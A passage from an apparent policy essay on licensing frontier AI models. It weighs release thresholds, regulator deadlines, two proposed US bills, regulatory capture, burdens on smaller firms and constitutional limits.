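P(dangerous) > C ÷ (C + H)

If *C* is $5 billion and *H* is $50 billion, the threshold is about 9%. The regulator should therefore hold the model after one objection, and release it if the second team finds no problem.

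The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If silence meant approval, a developer could get a model approved by flooding the regulator with documents, but if it meant refusal, an official could block a model forever without giving a reason. Of the two bills in Congress, the Kill Switch Act would have a company's appeal fail if the secretary did not answer within five days, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have an order lapse if the secretary did nothing.

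In this case, one unanswered objection leaves the risk at 32%, well above the threshold, so the model should stay on hold briefly. The law could allow one 15-day extension, after which the dispute would go to a judge.

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer in the same dispute would not need permission to release the model, so it could do so while it argued with its verifier. Only a finding of imminent catastrophic risk would force the verifier to alert the commerce secretary, who would have no deadline for responding.

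### Objections

Even a month's delay can be harmful. Hospitals need the new model immediately if attackers already have similar tools, and a foreign rival may not wait at all. Letting hospitals and other defenders use the model during the review would reduce the first problem. The second is harder to solve, but a developer several months ahead of its rivals can wait 30 days without losing its lead. The law could also allow faster approval when no evaluator objects.

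Regulatory capture is also possible, because the people who can evaluate a frontier model have often worked for a developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms for supervisors and a waiting period before they can take a job with the company. In the disputed case, a captured regulator would have to overrule two teams and an engineer in a published decision. That would be embarrassing but possible, especially if both teams depended on the same developer for future work. As with any system of vetoes, the people who hold them need interests that really differ.

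Rules can protect large companies from new competitors. A $20 million review would cost a company that earns $100 billion 0.02% of its income, but it would cost one that earns $100 million 20%. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring a verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a smaller company could then build a dangerous model without a verifier. A common fund could pay for smaller companies' reviews, and tests of what models can do could be used to decide which models need a full review.

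In the United States, courts might also strike down a licensing law. In the 1990s, an encryption researcher persuaded a federal court that computer code could count as speech protected by the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers write, but not a model's trained parameters. They expect courts to accept licensing if it includes procedural safeguards such as a prompt decision and a way to appeal. Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

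An agency would also need clear authority from Congress. Courts are unlikely to let it base a licensing system on an old law about something else, because they expect Congress to decide such important questions. Both bills would give officials explicit powers, which is a good reason to prefer them to another executive order.

Mark and Scher see slow procedure as the greater obstacle. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its final choice, and a company can then challenge the result in court. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules, and the computing used for the largest models may double in that time. Congress could reduce the problem by putting the deadlines and the right of appeal in the statute and letting the agency update only the tests. Developers would then know how officials had to reach a decision, even when the tests changed.
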